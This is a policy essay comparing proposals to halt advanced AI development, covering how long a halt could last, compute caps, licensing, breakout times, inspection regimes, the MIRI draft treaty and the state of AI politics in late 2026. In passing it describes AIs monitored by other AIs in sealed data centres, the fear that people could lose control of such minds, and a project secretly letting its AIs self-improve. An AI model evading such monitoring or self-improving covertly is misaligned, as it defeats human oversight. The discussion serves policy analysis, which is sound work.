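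Suppose a halt lasts ten years and the world's stock of AI chips grows tenfold. Suppose better algorithms also halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, which is slower than the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition. By the end, the chips could do about 10 × 2^10, or roughly 10,000, times as much useful training per day as at the start. Training that would have taken a year would take less than an hour, if developers could spread it over every chip.

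Few chips and ideas would accumulate during a six-month pause. The objection applies much more strongly to the 2025 statement, which forbids only superintelligence and would let companies gather chips and ideas for anything short of it. Yudkowsky's halt would allow the least accumulation, since he wants governments to shut down the large clusters of chips and keep lowering the limit on computing power for training. *A Narrow Path* falls in between. Its rule against AIs improving AIs would slow the growth of ideas, but Miotti expects AI to automate most labour during the twenty years, which would take an enormous number of chips.

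### AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

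The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, both governments raise a ceiling on AI abilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they hold it at the level of the most gifted humans and put billions of these AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI want what people intend. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and no one builds superintelligence until after that.

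The date is more a hope than a deadline. The pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors.

Kokotajlo accepts the accumulation objection, saying that if the deal broke down, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal began. This would remove the added chips but not the new ideas, which would mostly be public because Plan A requires AI projects to publish essentially all their research. The demolition would also have to happen when the two governments trusted each other least.

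Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the build-up could itself break the deal. By the 2030s, one project that secretly set its AIs to improving their own software might have superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to do it first. The number of projects able to do it would also keep growing. Forethought concedes that this is a small drawback for someone very pessimistic about what would happen without a deal.

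Part of the problem comes from who may build under Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly would be terrible, because whoever controlled it might use an army of brilliant AIs to seize power, so he wants companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders. But each of those companies might cheat. MAGIC would have far fewer potential cheats, but it would concentrate power in the way he fears.

Alexander's main reason for not waiting much longer is that agreements fall apart, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. He adds that China might have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, which could produce a dangerous AI after more than a decade, and that better technology will eventually let people train such systems on modest hardware. A long delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent.

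These are good arguments against waiting fifty years, but weaker ones against twenty. The START treaties on nuclear arms lasted about thirty years, according to *Executive summary*, a digest of the scenario. It also reports that Plan A is somewhat sympathetic to stopping completely, and that the choice may depend on how long one expects a deal with China to hold.

Plan A's modelling, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040. If the risk stayed the same each year, a deal with even odds of lasting ten years would have a one in four chance of lasting twenty.

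Plan A and *A Narrow Path* differ most over who should do the safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. Until researchers can trust the AIs, guards and other AIs would watch them in sealed data centres. One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks this is hopeless because people would lose control of millions of such minds whatever the regulations. *A Narrow Path* would rule out this approach because it bans AIs from improving AIs, which would leave most of the work to humans. Given Kokotajlo's doubts about one decade, it is hard to be confident that they would finish in two decades.

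## How a halt would be enforced and agreed

Whether a halt lasts one year or twenty, someone must be able to detect violations by developers and respond to them. The seven proposals range from one with no enforcement to one that would enforce a halt even at some risk of nuclear war.

### Requests, lawsuits and controls in chips

The 2025 statement, which Hardin prints in full, calls for a prohibition. That presumably means a law, but the signatories do not suggest who would pass it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

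The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter left enforcement to the laboratories at first, with governments to step in if that failed. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, it did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

Aguirre combines compute accounting, caps, liability and tiered safety standards. Liability requires the least administration because injured people enforce it by suing. Developers could avoid his no-fault rule by showing that their system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it has strong enough guarantees of safety and control. But nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that expects AGI to win it much of the world economy may accept the cost of lawsuits, so the caps have to deal with those cases.

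In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes enforcing the caps partly through the chips themselves. Each chip would have a known location and switch off in the wrong place. Other controls would limit the size of clusters by letting a chip connect only to chips on an approved list. A regulator could also license a chip to do a fixed amount of computation, after which it would need new permission. If the allowance were small, the regulator could stop a model by declining to renew the allowance.

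Keep the Future Human gives an example timetable that begins with a pause in the United States, followed by American licensing. The United States could lift the pause if other countries did not comply. This makes it easier to win support in Washington for a first step, but it also means that one rival's refusal to comply could end the whole effort.

### Licences and breakout time

*A Narrow Path* gives most of the daily work to national regulators. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, would turn the existing AI safety institutes into independent agencies that issue three kinds of licence. A company would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, and would have to track their hardware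 and know who their customers are. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, granted automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. The agency could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue offenders under criminal law.

A company would have to show that its model is safe before, during and after development, but nobody has a test that can prove this. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Miotti would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is right if the danger is extinction. But a lenient regulator would still approve plans it could not check.

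The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre. Miotti explained why to the Future of Life Institute, using an analogy with nuclear programmes. If a government limits only the size of training runs, a company can legally own an enormous data centre and complete a forbidden run in it before anyone reacts. Limiting the data centre's computing power lengthens the breakout time, which is how long a rule-breaker would need to complete such a run.

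The breakout time is the size of the run divided by the speed of the chips. Miotti calls his limit "pretty high" but gives no figure in the interview, so the numbers here are illustrative. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the speed at which Aguirre would cap a running model, a data centre would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Chips rarely work at full speed, and at half speed the run would take about 232 days. Inspectors who visited every six months could miss the faster run but would be on site at least once during the slower one.

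Miotti wants breakout to take years, even for someone who smuggles in more chips. A data centre limited to 10^19 FLOP per second would need a little over three years at full speed to complete the same run. That limit is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, far fewer than the leading companies use.

Better algorithms shorten breakout times, just as they weaken compute caps. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the 116-day breakout time would shrink to 39 days after one year. A cheat might also spread a training run over several data centres. Miotti replies that chips exchange data much more slowly over the internet than inside one building, and that inspections and sanctions can deal with the remaining risk. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence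 Research Institute (MIRI), is less sure, because he thinks progress in distributed training could force governments to monitor much smaller clusters.

### An agency like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. *A Narrow Path* proposes a similar commission for AI, which would track each country's computing power and check that national regulators enforce the safety conditions. Member states would also watch one another.

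Miotti thinks enforcement could start with in-person inspections. Large data centres are hard to hide because they are expensive, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from very few suppliers. Later, inspectors might be able to use the chips themselves to verify that they are running only licensed work, which would allow closer monitoring than is possible for nuclear programmes. Such chips existed only as prototypes when he described them in 2024.

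Finding declared data centres is easier than proving that a state has no hidden chips. According to Barnett, a state that obeys the rules must convince its rivals that it has none, including at military sites that it does not want foreigners to enter. A government that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing AI too.

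Barnett also explains why a halt has to come before somebody trains a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as giant ones. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a catastrophic successor, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so governments may soon face this harder task, or may already.

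### Air strikes and the MIRI draft agreement

In his TIME article, Yudkowsky called on governments to close the large clusters and track every AI chip sold. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

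Some readers accused him of advocating violence or nuclear first strikes. He answered on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose one should be honest about it. He wanted the allies to announce the policy well in advance so that nobody would build a data centre thinking they were bluffing.

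Yudkowsky's precedent for striking a data centre is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Russia, his example of a country that might refuse to join, has thousands. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to strike a country that had signed nothing. Someone who is almost certain that the data centre would kill everyone can still think a strike is worth the risk of starting a nuclear war, but someone who puts the danger at 10% or 20% could reasonably refuse.

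MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, expanded his few paragraphs into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Members would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and inspections, then move them into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory onward.

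An unmonitored site could hold at most the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. One commenter thought this too strict, because they calculated that 16 chips at half speed would need almost 2,000 years to repeat the largest training runs of the time. But the same chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in only about four years. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a lower limit of perhaps eight. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people would lose something, but they would rather hamper a few hobbyists by setting the limit slightly too low than risk everyone's death by setting it slightly too high.

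The draft is milder than the TIME article in some ways. People could keep using existing AI, and the coalition would first put pressure on outsiders through sanctions and visa bans. If needed, the coalition could also "disrupt" the development of superintelligence, a vague term that could include an air strike. The draft goes further than the article in another way, by restricting research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Officials would interview researchers about their work and rely on whistleblowers. Barnett thinks this could succeed because few people can advance the field, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. He concedes that it would work much less well once AI systems can do the research.

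MIRI's researchers estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. The researchers admit that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and create some risk of authoritarian rule.

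| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Not named | None given |
| 2023 letter | Laboratories, then governments | A verifiable pause or, failing that, a moratorium |
| PauseAI | An international agency | Approval of large training runs |
| Aguirre | The United States first, later an international agency | Compute accounting, caps, liability, controls in chips |
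| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Member states | National moratoriums, with audits of smaller runs |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators and an international commission | Licences, limits on data centres, inspections, sanctions |
| Yudkowsky | An alliance that includes nuclear powers | Tracking of all chips, closure of large clusters, air strikes if necessary |

### Why a country would join, and whether it would stay

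Miotti mainly argues to governments that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten their own citizens. He also proposes sanctioning countries that break the rules and giving those that follow them a share of what GUARD, the plan's joint laboratory, produces. The MIRI draft similarly offers security and access to AI infrastructure. These offers are decent for a country with no AI industry of its own, but weaker for the United States and China, which would give up the most and could probably build much of what GUARD would offer.

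In 2025, a critic of *A Narrow Path* examined how the plan would fare in Chinese politics and found problems at four levels. The plan relies on regulators independent of political decisions, but Chinese agencies answer to the Party and often yield to its priorities or to industry. The critic would accept competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear sector, where the IAEA inspects sites alongside Party-led agencies.

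Local officials are another weak point because they gain from growth and prestige, which gives them reason to protect a successful AI company. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in two northern provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The critic recommends strong central supervision and suggests that an international body offer local officials training and equipment as a polite way to observe their work.

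The companies might comply with the rules on paper but evade them in practice, since their internal oversight is often weak. Better technical monitoring would help. The critic also wonders whether the Party committees inside technology firms could enforce the rules if they took the danger seriously.

Finally, China might sign while it needs foreign chips and leave once it can make its own. The critic proposes restricting trade with countries that leave and offering those that stay access to advanced chips, senior roles in GUARD and an early promise to share profits. *A Narrow Path* does not address defection by states until Phase 1, which the critic considers too late.

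The last of these points is the most persuasive, and it applies at least as well to the United States, which already designs the leading chips and has less to fear from exclusion. The critic acknowledges that the US government and American labs may be the bigger obstacle for now. The remedies also partly conflict. Giving the Party more control might make enforcement more competent, but foreign governments would then have to trust the same authority that might later decide to cheat.

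### The objection from authoritarian control

Some people fear superintelligence less than they fear an institution with the power to stop everyone on Earth from building it. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer raised this concern with Miotti, he replied that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear or biological weapon in the back garden, and that few people call this totalitarian. He also argued that delay makes the problem worse, because governments can now contain dangerous AI by watching a few large data centres, but would have to watch every home if it spread that far.

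His examples show that people accept some absolute prohibitions, but they are less encouraging about enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme after signing it. AI chips also have far more legitimate uses than plutonium. One critic, who had advised the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

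*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, separates the direct effect of a rule from the powers that governments acquire to enforce it. Banning cocaine, for example, led to no-knock raids and street searches as well as less cocaine. The post's guess is that the chip rules in Plan A would raise prices by a few percent, while computation gets about 30% cheaper every year. At that rate, a 5% rise would set buyers back by about seven weeks. Plan A lets AI development continue, though, so a halt would have a much larger direct effect.

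Chip rules of this kind seem compatible with a free society as long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips. Restrictions on research are harder to defend, since officials would question scientists about their ideas and might have to track where they live. Barnett thinks governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if algorithms improved until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A government that still wanted a halt would then need the kind of surveillance Miotti hopes to avoid.

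### Routes to adoption

An open letter is quick and can show that many kinds of people share a concern, but signatories don't have to agree on a law. A protest movement like PauseAI takes longer to build but can keep up the pressure after the news stops covering a letter. Written scenarios sometimes reach powerful readers directly. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the forerunner of the scenario that contains Plan A.

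Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI drafts policies against superintelligence, then briefs lawmakers and everyone else relevant in the democratic process and asks them to take a public position. It has written draft bills for Britain and the United States. In a British pilot after *A Narrow Path*, for which ControlAI gives no date, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties backed its campaign in under three months. ControlAI says this was more than one in three of those it briefed, so it probably briefed about sixty people.

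The success rate is high for a small group, although the two houses of Parliament have about 1,400 members. The supporters recognised a risk of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but neither position commits them to vote for a twenty-year ban.

ControlAI also has to compete with simpler demands, such as a ban on new American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose such a ban because companies could still build dangerous AI without new data centres. These bans have more public support than any of the seven proposals has won. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution.

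### The political position in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account of the talks included a call to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026). In September, the two governments had already announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A treaty like MIRI's would need such contacts, but nothing the presidents have announced limits what a company may train or lets either country inspect the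 other.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is a real pause by a leading laboratory, which the 2023 letter never obtained. But it is voluntary, Anthropic can end it and has continued smaller-scale research, and competitors are free to carry on. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

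OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it.

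Even with a better measure, OpenAI's plan would leave the companies to agree on a limit among themselves, and that limit could rise well past human ability. *A Narrow Path* would have governments keep AI below superintelligence by law. An agreement among competitors may also be illegal. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful pact, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). If a law required companies to stop, they would not need to make such a pact.
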